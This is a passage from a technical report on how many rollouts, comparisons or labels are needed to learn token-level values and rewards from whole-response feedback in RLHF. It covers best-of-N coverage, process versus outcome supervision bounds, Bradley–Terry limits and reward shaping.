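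The formula does not depend on n, the number of remaining tokens, but the policy has to generate more tokens when rollouts are longer. With 500 tokens to go, 76,000 rollouts come to about 38 million tokens for a single choice. Errors also add up if the learner builds a whole response this way. Each choice can lose up to ε relative to what π would have earned, so keeping the total loss below ε over H choices requires a tolerance of ε/H per choice and at least H² times as many rollouts per candidate. Long responses therefore need many rollouts, but the number grows as a power of H rather than exponentially.

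This is consistent with the exponential lower bound for a single hidden response. If π is uniform in that example, every token's value under π is nearly zero, so any choice is within ε of the best. Few rollouts are needed because the chosen token only has to be within ε of the best under π, rather than the best under Q\*.

### Value under the current policy and value under good play

Suppose token A always leads to a response with a reward of 0.5. After token B, the current policy writes a response with a reward of 1 in 10% of cases and a reward of 0 in the rest. Rollouts correctly estimate the current policy's expected reward as 0.5 after A and 0.1 after B. But a policy that had learned how to continue after B would get a higher reward by choosing B. If π is the reference policy and β = 0.1, Q\* is 0.5 for A and 0.1·log(0.9 + 0.1e^10), or about 0.77, for B.

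Plain averaging of the rollouts' rewards discards information needed to estimate the best token. In the previous section's formula, Q\* is β times the log of the average of e^(r/β) over completions from the reference policy. A learner that samples from that policy can therefore estimate Q\* by averaging e^(r/β) instead of r, then taking the log and multiplying by β. As β becomes very large, this estimate approaches the plain average of r.

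The drawback is that the estimate is noisy. At β = 0.1, a response with reward 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a response with reward 0, so the estimate can depend on a few high-reward rollouts. In the worst case, the number of rollouts needed grows in proportion to e^(1/β), though it still doesn't grow with response length. When β is small, plain rollout averages are much easier to estimate, but they may favour the wrong token.

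*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measured, outside language, how often the best action (the counterpart of a token) is the one with the highest average return when all later actions are random. It tabulated every state of 155 deterministic environments, mostly short versions of Atari and other video games, and computed these averages exactly. Always picking the action with the highest average was optimal in 104 of the 155. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

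For the remaining environments, they add lookahead. Their algorithm tries every sequence of the next d actions, samples m rollouts after each sequence, commits to the first action of the best one and repeats the process at the next position. In the notation for text, this takes H²K^d·m token draws. Since K^d·m equals K raised to the power d + log_K m, they call

$$H_{\mathrm{eff}}=d+\log_K m$$

the effective horizon, using the d and m that make it smallest while still finding an optimal policy at least half the time. With 50 candidates, one step of lookahead and 2,500 rollouts per candidate, the effective horizon is 3. The search then takes as many rollouts per position as there are three-token sequences.

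In a small example where only one full sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about the full length of the sequence. In another, where each correct action earns 1 point, the effective horizon is short and barely grows with length. It stays equally short if the environment gives all those points at the end, because a random rollout that begins with a correct action still earns more points on average than one that begins with a wrong action.

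The delayed case describes a sequence-level reward with partial credit. Such a reward is hard to learn from when almost every response scores the same, but delaying it until the end does not by itself make the search exponential. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites Laidlaw and colleagues for the claim that dense per-token rewards make optimisation easier. The example supports only the narrower claim that denser rewards can help when they add information about partial progress. Spreading an unchanged total over the tokens does not change the effective horizon.

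Across the 155 environments, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed and was typically off by a factor of about 31. The worst-case bound had a correlation of 0.24 and was typically off by a factor of 7 × 10^10. The effective horizon's accuracy may not carry over to language models. Text generation is also deterministic, but the environments had only 3 to 18 actions, while looking two steps ahead with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens means considering about a billion sequences. The measure also ignores generalisation, so it doesn't account for a learner applying what it learned at one prefix to a similar one. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to random transitions.

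### Spending rollouts and comparisons well

Giving every candidate token the same number of rollouts wastes some of them, since a token that averages 0.1 over its first hundred rollouts is very unlikely to overtake one that averages 0.6. Deciding how to divide the rollouts is what statisticians call best-arm identification. An "arm" is an option with an unknown average payoff, here a candidate token, and the goal is to identify the best arm in few trials. Standard methods stop sampling an arm once it has clearly fallen behind. The number of trials an arm needs is then proportional to one over the square of its gap to the best, so a token that trails by 0.5 needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many rollouts as one that trails by 0.1.

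No method can go below a certain minimum. Suppose that one of 50 tokens leads to a good response 60% of the time and the other 49 do so 50% of the time. A learner that is right at least 95% of the time on every such problem must be able to distinguish this situation from one in which some weaker token really succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. Each rollout of that token provides an expected log-likelihood ratio of

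$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4}\approx 0.0204,$$

and distinguishing two situations with a 5% error rate in each takes at least 0.9·ln 19, or 2.65. The learner therefore needs an average of about 130 rollouts for each weaker token, or 6,400 in all. The simple count of 76,000 is within a factor of 12 of that minimum, so clever allocation can make the search cheaper but not cheap.

Human comparisons also need repeating, because a single one is noisy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that people prefer the better response with probability σ(0.5), about 62%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of m independent comparisons is wrong with probability at most exp(−2m·0.1225²). This bound is 5% at m = 100, so about 100 comparisons suffice for 95% confidence. The bound is conservative here, and a normal approximation gives 43. By the likelihood-ratio argument,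 even a procedure that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear needs at least about 22 comparisons on average.

Finding the best of several candidates from comparisons alone is called the duelling bandits problem. One simple method is a knockout tournament. With 50 candidates, the tournament has 49 matches, and the best candidate plays at most six of them. If it beats every rival with a probability of at least 62%, then 160 comparisons per match, or 7,840 in total, keep its chance of losing any match below 5%. The minimum number of comparisons needed also grows in proportion to the number of candidates, because each weaker one must be compared enough times to rule it out.

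In this setting, a judge can only compare completions sampled after two tokens, and the token whose completions win more often may not have the higher average reward. Suppose every completion after token A has a reward of 0, while 80% of completions after token B have a reward of 1 and the other 20% have a reward of −10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B wins 58% of the comparisons (0.8·σ(1) ≈ 0.58), but its average reward is −1.2. With three or more tokens, the preferences can form a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, even though the model rules out cycles between fixed responses. A developer who collects preferences between completions should therefore fit a reward to them and average it for each token, rather than count wins.

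### Rare responses and best-of-N

All of these counts assume that the policy sometimes generates the responses that matter. If a good response has a probability of 0.001, the chance of missing it in N draws is 0.999^N, which is still 37% after 1,000 draws. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 draws, or in general about 3/p draws for a response of probability p.

These numbers determine how well best-of-N sampling works. In best-of-N, a model writes N complete responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure a model's coverage by

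$$\mathcal{C}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\mid x)}\right],$$

where 𝒴\*ₓ is the set of all best responses to prompt x. This is the expected number of draws until the first best response, averaged over prompts, and lower is better. With exact rewards, best-of-N misses every best response with probability at most 𝒞/N, so about 𝒞/ε draws per prompt are enough for a failure rate of ε.

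The definition counts a set of responses rather than a single text. Getting one specific 500-token response would take too many samples to be practical, but many equally good responses can have a combined probability of 10%.

𝒞 can be misleading, though, because it averages over prompts. Suppose the model writes a best response with probability 0.1 on 99% of prompts and with probability 0.00001 on the remaining 1%. Then 𝒞 is about 1,010, almost entirely because of the hard prompts. Fifty draws per prompt fail to include a best response only 1.5% of the time, but the bound requires about 67,000 draws to guarantee that rate.

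Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *The Coverage Principle* by using a measure called the coverage profile. For a random prompt and a response sampled from a target policy π, the profile is the probability that π is at least N times as likely as the model to produce that response. In the example, if the target writes only best responses, in proportion to the model's probabilities for them, the profile at N = 50 is 1%, the share of hard prompts. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

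The KL divergence between the training distribution and a pretrained model generally grows with response length, and a bound based on it predicts that the required N grows exponentially. In their experiments on a graph reasoning task, the divergence grew with length, but the coverage profile after training did not. This suggests that sampling can remain practical for long responses, provided that the pretraining data contain good responses. However, the task was small and synthetic, and the theory assumes that the model family can represent the data distribution exactly.

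Drawing more samples can also make the result worse when the reward model is imperfect. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the shortfall in true reward, up to constants and a logarithm, by

$$\frac{C}{N}+\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{RM}},$$

where C measures coverage of the target policy and ε_RM is the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the original model. The first term falls with N because good responses become more likely to appear. The second rises because a large sample is more likely to contain a bad response with a mistakenly high score. With C = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, the expression is 0.54 at N = 20, 0.19 at N = 159 and 0.55 at N = 3,000. The constants are missing, so only the shape is informative. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy likewise rose with N at first and then fell. Plain rollout averages are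 less exposed to this problem, since an average dilutes one wrongly scored response while a maximum selects it.

Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the policy that generates the samples changes during training. Consider three responses with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0 and current probabilities 0.05, 0.75 and 0.20. One exact gradient step of size 1 on the log-weights raises the average reward from 0.725 to 0.760 but lowers the probability of the best response from 5% to 4.7%. This happens because the policy generates the second-best response far more often, so that response gets a larger update.

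Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that this effect can become extreme. They construct a problem in which the base model writes the best response at least one time in six, yet basic policy-gradient training drives that probability exponentially close to zero before it recovers. This happens even with exact gradients, and a KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent it. In the simplified linear models they analyse, repeatedly resetting the reference policy to the latest policy avoids the problem. The result is a worst case, but it shows that good coverage at the start of a run does not guarantee good coverage later.

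### Scoring a response before it is finished

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so some methods skip them and give the unfinished response to an ordinary reward model. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is unreliable. The Bradley–Terry loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so a reward model can give an unfinished response any score without changing its training loss. For example, it could score every unfinished response 0 and put the whole reward on the last token, which would give no guidance until the response was over.

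Measurements suggest that reward models often score prefixes poorly, even though a neural network need not give arbitrary scores just because the loss permits them. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained standard reward models from seven base models and tested how often they could identify the preferred response from the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on full responses.

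Part of the difficulty is that a good opening doesn't always lead to a good response. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found that reward models favoured the prefix of the eventually preferred response 57% of the time after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. When strong language models judged the prefixes alone, the reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time, so the reward models were detecting something about the visible text. Even a perfect estimate of Q^π would not reliably predict the final preference from five tokens.

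Other results look much better, but they don't show that a reward model can choose between next tokens. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), the score of the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with the final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations that rise from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third, on 50 prompts. Some responses in *InCo-DPO* were shorter than 100 tokens, so their partial and final scores were identical. If the correlations pool different prompts, they also reflect score differences between prompts, which don't help a learner choose between two continuations of the same prefix.

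Training on partial responses makes their scores more accurate. Nikulkov added a penalty that pulls the score at each token towards the final score, and accuracy on half responses rose to between 58% and 89%, with little change on full ones. The resulting score estimates the expected final reward under the policy that generated the training responses, so, like a rollout average, it may not match Q\*.

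Rashid and colleagues instead trained a reward model on pairs of prefixes, labelling each prefix by whether its full response was preferred, and used its scores to adjust next-token probabilities as the language model wrote. On summarisation, this method's average reward was 2.36, compared with 1.57 for a method that used a full-response reward model and 2.2 for best-of-10. On a broader set of instructions, best-of-10 did best with 1.15, compared with 0.21 for the prefix method and 0.01 for the full-response method. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the computation needed to write one response, while the prefix scores added between 0.47 and 4.3 times, depending on the relative sizes of the language model and the reward model.

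## When sequence-level labels need few samples, and when they do not

Exhaustive search is necessary when the score of one response gives no information about any other. At the opposite extreme, the reward is a sum of separate rewards for each position:

$$r(y) = f_1(y_1) + f_2(y_2) + \dots + f_H(y_H).$$

Suppose a response has H positions with K possible tokens at each, and its reward is the sum of one value per position that depends only on the token there. The learner sees only the exact total for each finished response. It scores one arbitrary response, then changes one position at a time, trying each of the other K − 1 tokens there. Each change in the total shows how much better or worse the new token is, and the best response combines the best token from every position. This takes 1 + H(K − 1) scores. For K = 2 and H = 20, that is 21 scores, compared with 1,048,576 to score every possible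 response.

If the scores are noisy, scoring random responses gives more accurate estimates than changing one position at a time. In the example with K = 2 and H = 20, suppose the learner collects N scores, each with error variance v. If it divides them equally among the 21 responses, the estimated difference between the two tokens at a position has variance 42v/N. If it scores N random responses and fits the additive model by least squares, the variance is about 4v/N, because every score helps estimate the difference at all 20 positions.

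Real rewards aren't additive, since the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it. The theoretical results below make weaker assumptions than additivity, and the number of samples needed depends on which of those assumptions hold for text.

### Recovering per-step rewards from totals

Researchers who study mathematical reasoning call labels on whole solutions "outcome supervision" and labels on individual steps "process supervision". In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of solutions to math problems. Step labels worked well enough to attract further investment, despite the human effort they require.

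Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes is inherently harder. In their setting, a data policy has generated N responses, each with an exact total reward between 0 and 1. The learner has M candidate models of the per-step reward, one of which is correct. It picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals, measured by squared error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π then satisfies

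$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(M/\delta)}{N}},$$

where J(π) is the policy's true expected total reward, Ĵ(π) is the total that the fitted model predicts, and ≲ hides a constant. C measures coverage. For each step, state and action, divide the probability that π reaches the state and takes the action by the same probability under the data policy. C is the largest of these ratios.

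A developer can therefore use the fitted model to fill in the missing step rewards, then run any algorithm designed for per-step rewards. The algorithm's guarantee worsens only by an error of the size given above, provided C is bounded for every policy the algorithm might return. A more cautious algorithm, which evaluates each policy under an unfavourable reward model consistent with the data, needs the data to cover only the optimal policy.

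The number of labels grows as H³ rather than exponentially, but this is an advantage only for fairly long responses. If we ignore the hidden constant and take C = 2, log(M/δ) = 10 and a tolerated error of 0.1, the formula gives 16 million labels at H = 20, which is more than the 1,048,576 possible responses when K = 2. At H = 40 it gives 128 million labels, while the number of possible responses is about 10^12.

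The proof is difficult because errors can cancel. A fitted model might overrate the first half of every response by 0.3, underrate the second half by 0.3, and still get every total right. Jia and colleagues show that such errors do little harm when different responses pass through the same states. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and two endings can follow it. What happens after the state doesn't depend on how the learner got there, so the data contain all four combinations. If the model predicts all four totals accurately, its error must be nearly the same for both openings and nearly the opposite for both endings. The errors then also cancel for a new policy that combines the pieces in different proportions.

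States where this fails must be rare in the data, because otherwise the totals would not fit. A new policy visits them at most C times as often as the data policy did. The argument accounts for the difference between the policies one state at a time, without multiplying the ratios along a whole response, because their product would grow exponentially.

### Coverage when the state is the whole prefix

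In text generation, the state is the prefix, which contains every token written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last prefix and the last token together make up the whole response, so C is at least as large as the largest ratio between the probabilities of whole responses. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO and suggest that their improved bound is more useful in areas such as robotics, where different sequences of actions can reach the same position.

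In the additive example, C depends heavily on how the state is defined. Suppose K = 2, H = 20, the data are uniformly random, and the target policy always writes the best response. If the state records only the position, each ratio is 2, so C = 2. If the state is the prefix, C = 2^20, although the reward and the data are the same.

The problem is still easy, so the density ratio is the wrong measure of coverage here. A better measure is the largest possible ratio of an additive model's squared error on the target response to its average squared error on the data. This equals 1 + H(K−1), or 21. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, notes that theorists can relax the coverage condition in this way, by testing it only on functions in the chosen class.

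The KL penalty can also limit C. Suppose the data come from the reference policy and total rewards lie between 0 and V. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)} \le e^{V/\beta},$$

because Z(x) is at least 1. For V = 1, the limit is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, whatever the length of the response. In their guarantee for DPO, Jia and colleagues assume that every policy under consideration stays within this range of the reference policy. Under that assumption, the coverage term in their bound cannot grow exponentially with length, even for text.

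The limit is useful only if V/β stays moderate. In Rege's exponential lower bound, the reward grows in proportion to length, so e^(V/β) grows exponentially with length. A weak KL penalty has a similar effect because it lets the optimal policy concentrate on responses that the reference policy almost never generates.

### Using any policy's advantage as a reward

Jia and colleagues also study learners that can sample rollouts from a prefix. Let μ be any policy, and let Adv^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s) be the expected gain from choosing token a at prefix s when μ writes everything afterwards. They prove that using this advantage as the per-step reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For text without a KL penalty, the reason is a telescoping sum like the one for the optimal advantage:

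$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{Adv}^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = r(x,y) - V^{\mu}(x).$$

Every response to the same prompt loses the same constant, so their ranking doesn't change. Subtracting a KL penalty afterwards preserves the equivalence.

The same isn't true of Q^μ. Suppose every response that begins with token A gets a reward of 0.6. After token B, one continuation gets 1 and all others get 0, and μ generates the continuation with reward 1 10% of the time. At the prompt, μ picks A or B with equal probability, so V^μ(x) is 0.35.

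| Response | True reward | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then any continuation | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| B, then the good continuation | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.90 = 0.65 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q^μ chooses A, the worse response. Each Q^μ already includes the expected final reward, so the sum counts that reward more than once. The sum also penalises B because μ tends to continue badly.

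The advantages favour B only when the learner adds them over the whole response. At the first position alone they favour A, for the same reason that rollout averages can favour the wrong token. The O(K) count for finding the best next token therefore depends on using the optimal policy's advantage. With an arbitrary policy's advantage, the training algorithm still has to look ahead.

When the advantage is estimated, the additional shortfall is at most 2H√C times the root-mean-square error of the estimate, where C must now cover every possible policy. For text with a single prompt, C is at least K^H, because for each of the K^H responses there is a policy that writes it with certainty, and no data distribution can give every response a probability above K^(−H). The exact equivalence holds for language models, but the error bound is too loose to show that an estimated advantage is accurate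 enough.

### Whole-response labels that hide useful information

In online learning, the learner generates its own responses and receives labels for them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves that about C_cov·d·H³/ε² responses with outcome labels are enough to get within ε of the optimal policy. C_cov is the coverage ratio that the best possible data distribution would achieve against every policy under consideration, and d measures the complexity of the candidate reward and value functions. For deterministic transitions, which include text generation, the paper gives a simpler algorithm with a similar guarantee. It also extends the main result to preferences.

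These guarantees depend on how the learner explores. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a response has two steps. The first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for token A and 0.19 for token B. A wrong candidate model assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to A and 0.39 to B. The true rewards and the wrong model both give a total of 0.39 for responses that end in B. A learner that starts from the wrong model therefore keeps choosing B, which loses only 0.01 per response, and never collects evidence against the model, however many responses it samples. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by fitting rewards and values together and favouring optimistic estimates.

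Chen and colleagues then construct problems in which per-step rewards are exponentially better. There are N possible first actions, each represented by a unit vector a with d coordinates, and one of them is the hidden best action v. The second state is simply the first action, and the second action has no effect on the reward. The two step rewards are

$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[\max(0,\,a\cdot v - b) + a\cdot v + 1\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - a\cdot v\big].$$

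The threshold b is high enough that the maximum is zero unless a = v. A learner that receives the step rewards can use r₂, which is linear in a, to estimate v from about d²/ε² responses. The two a·v terms cancel in the total, so the total is 2/3 for every wrong action and slightly more for v. A learner that receives only totals therefore has to try the actions one by one, and N can be exponential in d.

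This construction includes deterministic text generation, since the second state is a prefix containing the first token. However, the response has only two tokens, and the difficulty comes from a vocabulary whose size is exponential in d. The number of responses needed to learn from totals is only proportional to the vocabulary size K. For K = 32,000, the construction needs d of about 51, so the comparison is roughly 32,000 responses against 2,600, ignoring constants.

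By an independent calculation, a small change also makes the separation exponential in length. Each of the N actions is spelled as a string of bits, with r₁ given when the string is complete and r₂ given at the next token. With 20 bits, there are about a million actions, and d must be about 68. Ignoring constants, learning from step rewards then takes about 4,700 responses, and learning from totals takes about a million. This is consistent with the polynomial upper bound because C_cov is also about a million.

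The step rewards have an advantage because r₁ and r₂ contain information about v that the total doesn't. A token-level reward computed only from whole-response labels cannot recover that information, so to get the benefit in this example, a developer would need human step labels or another separate source of it.

### Responses that succeed only if every step is right

A similar difficulty arises when one mistake makes the whole response fail. Ren and Xie consider an offline dataset in which a response earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They prove that a learner may need exponentially many labelled responses, even if transitions are deterministic and C is at most 2. Keeping the shortfall below 1/8 can require at least 2^(H−2) responses, which is 262,144 for H = 20.

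In the simplest version of this problem, each position has two possible tokens, one of which is correct, and the data are uniformly random. This is the same as the search for a single hidden response described earlier. With exact step labels, one response would be enough to find the answer, because the learner could keep each correct token and replace each incorrect one with the alternative.

The theorem of Jia and colleagues applies when the total reward is a sum of step rewards, but here it is a product, so the low value of C does not conflict with the theorem. Giving all of the reward at the last step turns the product into a sum, but the last state must then record whether every earlier token was correct. The data policy reaches the successful state with probability about 2^(−H), so C becomes exponential in H.

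The result is a reason for caution about tasks such as long proofs, but it assumes that the data almost never contain a success. That assumption may not hold for responses sampled from a capable pretrained model.

Emadi (2026) argues in *The Critical Horizon*, another unreviewed preprint, that long chains have a further problem because later steps blur the effect of earlier ones. In this model, the statistical signal from a step is multiplied by a factor η < 1 with each later step. With a starting signal strength of 0.2 and 10,000 outcomes, a step's effect remains detectable up to about 47 steps before the end if η = 0.85, and up to 72 if η = 0.90. Parallel rollouts extend this range only slightly, particularly when their outcomes are correlated.

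Emadi notes that these problems fall outside the coverage conditions of Jia and colleagues. But a step that is hard to evaluate for this reason also has little effect on the outcome under the current policy. In the first example, a step 47 steps from the end changes the probability of success by at most about half a percentage point. Missing such an effect lowers expected reward only slightly, although many small effects could add up, and an early mistake may matter more after the policy has improved.

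### How the number of labels grows with length

For rewards that do add up, Ren and Xie give upper and lower bounds on the number of labelled responses needed, and these match up to logarithmic factors. Each step reward lies between 0 and 1, and each label lies between 0 and H and is noisy but correct on average. A learner needs about H⁴C/ε² labelled responses to come within ε of the optimal policy, where C measures coverage of the optimal policy only. The upper bound assumes that the candidate reward and value functions are rich enough. The lower bound holds even for a deterministic chain with two actions and one state per step, which is the additive example with noise.

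A rough calculation shows where H⁴ comes from. A label between 0 and H can have a standard deviation of about H/2. The estimated difference between two tokens at one position then has a standard error of about H/√N, by the least-squares calculation above. The learner can easily confuse tokens that differ by less than this. Each such mistake can lower the reward by up to about H/√N, so mistakes at all H positions can lower it by up to about H²/√N. Setting that equal to ε gives N = H⁴/ε².

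The label's noise matters as much as the answer's length. For H = 20 and ε = 2, a tenth of the maximum total, H⁴/ε² is 40,000. This assumes the label's standard deviation is H/2, or half the scale. If it were 1 at every length, the same calculation would give 4H²/ε², or 400. Human ratings are probably noisier for long answers than for short ones, but there is no reason to expect their error to reach half the scale.

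Ren and Xie say that outcome labels require more samples than per-step labels by a factor of H, because they compare against an earlier lower bound of H³/ε² for per-step labels. That bound covers problems with random transitions. On Ren and Xie's deterministic chain, per-step labels would require only about H²/ε² responses, using the rule of choosing the token with the higher average step reward at each position, so the factor there is H².

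Papers also use different reward scales. Jia et al. and Chen et al. keep the total reward between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie let it grow to H. On the 0-to-1 scale, Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² becomes H²/ε², which is better than the H³ in Jia et al.'s bound by a factor of H.

### What a near-certain comparison reveals

Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on length when people compare two responses instead of scoring one, but the bound gains constants that depend on the preference model and can be very large. Theorem 4.2 of Zhong and colleagues bounds the shortfall of a policy learned from whole-response comparisons, and its constant grows like e^(2HLB), where H is the response length, L limits the size of each token's features and B limits the size of the reward model's weights. Each token's reward is then between −LB and LB, so the total rewards of two responses can differ by up to 2HLB.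 When HLB = 5, e^(2HLB) is about 22,000.

The constant comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between responses whose rewards differ by z carries an amount of information about z equal to

$$\sigma'(z) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}},$$

and the variance of an estimate from m comparisons is about 1/(m σ′(z)).

| True gap z | Chance that the worse response wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
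|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 12% | 38 |
| 5 | 0.7% | about 600 |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 88,000 |

Reward gaps of 10 and 8 both produce almost unanimous results, which makes it very easy to identify the better response but hard to measure the gap. In 1,000 comparisons, the better response wins every time with probability 96% if the gap is 10 and 72% if it is 8, so even that many results often cannot distinguish the two gaps. The size of the gap matters when the reward model has to weigh one quality against another, or when the KL-penalised objective determines how much probability to move.

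Jia and colleagues have a similar factor of e^(2V) in their preference bounds, where V is the range of total rewards, and call this kind of dependence a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model. This holds for a dataset that contains only lopsided pairs, but intermediate responses can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Estimating a reward gap of 10 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 88,000 direct comparisons, but only about 950 in total if four intermediate responses divide it into five gaps of 2. A dataset that pairs responses of similar quality can therefore need far fewer comparisons than the worst-case bound.

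The constant e^(2HLB) can also reintroduce exponential growth with response length H, which happens if L and B stay fixed as responses get longer. Doubling HLB from 5 to 10 raises the constant from about 22,000 to about 485 million. If the total reward stays within a fixed range, as it would if people's strength of preference didn't depend on length, LB shrinks in proportion to 1/H and the constant doesn't grow.

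### Two reward models fitted to the same comparisons

A token-level reward model does not necessarily need fewer comparisons than a sequence-level one. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025; not the other Jia cited in this report) analyses both kinds in the same online algorithm. In each episode, the algorithm generates two responses and receives one preference between them. It then chooses a policy that improves on the previous one even under the least favourable reward model that fits the preferences well.

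The sequence-level model is a weighted sum of d features of the whole response. The token-level model uses d features of each token and a separate set of weights for each position. Regret is the total shortfall over N episodes, and κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(z) within the allowed range of reward differences. The bounds, without logarithmic factors, are:

| | Sequence-level model | Token-level model |
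|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on regret | κd√N | κdH^(3/2)√N |
| Lower bound on regret | d√N | dH√N |
| Comparisons sufficient for a shortfall of ε | κ²d²/ε² | κ²d²H³/ε² |

The token-level bounds are worse because the model has dH weights to learn from the same kind of label. Part of the difference comes from scale, since the total of H token rewards can be H times as large. If ε is a fixed fraction of the possible total, the extra factor in the number of comparisons falls from H³ to H. Even then, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the d features of a whole response may need to be far more complex than those of a token, and κ can be much larger for the token-level model if its total reward has a wider range.

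In experiments by Jia, the token-level model did slightly better than the sequence-level model. After 300 episodes with batches of 32 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, its average accuracy on five benchmarks using LLaMA2-7B was 57.6%, against 57.1% for the sequence-level model. With Qwen2-7B, the averages were 72.4% and 71.8%. The token-level model gained about two points on school mathematics problems, while the sequence-level model did better on one or two of the other benchmarks. These results don't test the bounds directly, because the practical algorithm uses neural networks and approximate gradient steps. But they suggest that the extra factors of H need not appear in practice, perhaps because a neural network uses the same weights at every position.

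### Reconciling the polynomial bounds with the exhaustive count

The exhaustive count of K^n and the polynomial bounds make different assumptions about the reward, the data, the goal and the label.

| | Exhaustive count | Polynomial bounds | When the polynomial bound becomes exponential or very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | any pattern of scores is possible | the true reward is among M candidates, and log M is moderate | all good-or-bad patterns are possible, so log M is about 0.69·K^n |
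| Coverage | the best response can be anywhere | the data give the target policy's responses enough probability | one hidden response and uniform data, so C = K^n |
| Goal | the exact best next token | an average shortfall of at most ε | ε must be smaller than a tiny gap between two tokens |
| Label | an exact score | an exact score, a noisy score or a comparison | comparisons between responses with a very wide range of rewards |

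Learning from few sequence-level labels requires both a restricted set of reward models and good coverage. With one hidden response among 2^20, log M is only about 14, but a uniform policy almost never finds the response. Good coverage, in turn, doesn't help if every response has an unrelated score.

Allowing a small shortfall ε removes the need to distinguish tokens of nearly equal value, but the bounds on the number of samples still grow as 1/ε², so reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 multiplies them by 10,000.

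The coverage assumption is plausible when preference training starts from a capable model and uses a substantial KL penalty. The assumption about the reward is harder to defend. Gopalan and colleagues' example, described earlier, shows that DPO can make a policy worse when its model cannot represent the true reward, and more comparisons don't correct that error.

The polynomial bounds also do not cover computation. The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues has to solve a nested optimisation problem over all candidate reward and value functions, which they acknowledge is computationally inefficient. PPO instead takes noisy gradient steps based on the responses it samples. Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of process supervision in practice probably comes from such limitations of the algorithms. A token-level reward could therefore make training faster even when the whole-response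 labels contain enough information.

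## Getting token-level rewards from preference pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people's choices between finished responses depend only on each response's total reward. To reward every token, a developer has to divide that total among the tokens, and the comparisons do not determine how to divide it.

Suppose a prompt asks for 6 × 7 and the model answers either "It is 42" or "It is 41", each three tokens long. People prefer the correct answer 95% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 3. Both of these sets of token rewards fit:

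| | "It" | "is" | "42" | "41" | Total for "It is 42" | Total for "It is 41" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credit on the answer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Credit spread out | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

The two rows predict the same preferences, so no number of comparisons could show which one is right.

### Reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of change reward shaping. Shaping gives every prefix a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes each token's reward to

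$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the prefix after the token and Φ is zero once the response has ended. Setting Φ to 0 at the prompt, 1 after "It" and 2 after "It is" turns the first row of the table into the second.

As with the advantages, the potentials cancel over a whole response except at the prompt. The total reward of every response to x changes by the same −Φ(x), so the optimal policy stays the same. For text, the converse also holds. If two sets of token rewards give the same totals, apart from a constant for each prompt, some potential converts one set into the other. There is only one way to reach each prefix, so its potential can be the difference between the two sets accumulated up to that point, minus the constant.

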